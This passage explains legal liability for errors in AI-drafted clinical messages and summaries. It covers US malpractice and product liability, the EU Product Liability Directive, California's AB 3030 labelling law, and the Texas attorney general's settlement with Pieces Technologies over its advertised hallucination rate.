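In a typical US malpractice case, the patient must show that the clinician's care fell below a reasonable professional standard and caused an injury. A clinician who signs a note or sends a reply is responsible for it, and the fact that software wrote the text isn't a defence by itself. The hospital may also be liable for its employees' mistakes, or for choosing a tool carelessly or failing to monitor it. There is still little case law on language models, so it is unclear how courts will divide responsibility.

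It is unclear who would be liable for a believable error under this system. In the draft-reply simulation, most of the physicians missed each of the errors, so a doctor who misses one might argue that most competent colleagues would have missed it too. If a court agreed, the patient would have to seek compensation from the hospital or the developer. A court might instead decide that signing without checking is negligent, however common it is. Doctors also face a legal risk when they reject good advice, because the record may show that the software recommended the test the patient needed.

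Suing the developer can be difficult because US courts haven't always treated software as a product under product liability law, and a developer can argue that the clinician should have caught the error. Contracts may also shift the cost to the hospital. These obstacles help explain why provider groups want the FDA to place more responsibility on developers, although FDA rules alone wouldn't settle who pays an injured patient.

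The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier for patients to bring claims against manufacturers. It expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Patients won't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that a defect caused their injury. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect once the patient shows that it is likely. NHS organisations may remain liable for claims involving AI scribes, according to NHS England's guidance on these tools.

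California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, requires healthcare providers to label AI-generated messages about a patient's health and explain how to reach a person. Messages that a licensed professional has read and reviewed don't need the label. This exemption is reasonable only if reviewers catch errors. If they miss one, a patient could receive a faulty message with no sign that AI wrote it.

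### Texas and Pieces Technologies

General consumer law can apply to software that device law doesn't cover. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold software that summarised hospital patients' conditions and treatment, and at least four major Texas hospitals gave the company patient data. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The Texas attorney general investigated and alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and may have misled the hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and settled in September 2024 without paying a fine.

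The advertised rate would have been extremely hard to prove. Under the 3/n rule, the company would have to check about 300,000 summaries carefully and find no severe errors to show that such errors affect fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries. The rate also means little unless the company defines "severe" and says whether it counted sentences or whole summaries.

Under the settlement, if Pieces advertises such a measure, it must explain what the measure means and how it calculated the result, or hire an independent auditor to check its claims. It must also tell customers about known or reasonably knowable risks and give them the documentation they need to watch for patterns of inaccuracy. These terms bind only Pieces, but any hospital could ask for the same information before signing a contract. The terms don't require Pieces to flag each doubtful statement, so a clinician could know the product's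 overall error rate and still have no warning that the summary on the screen may be wrong.
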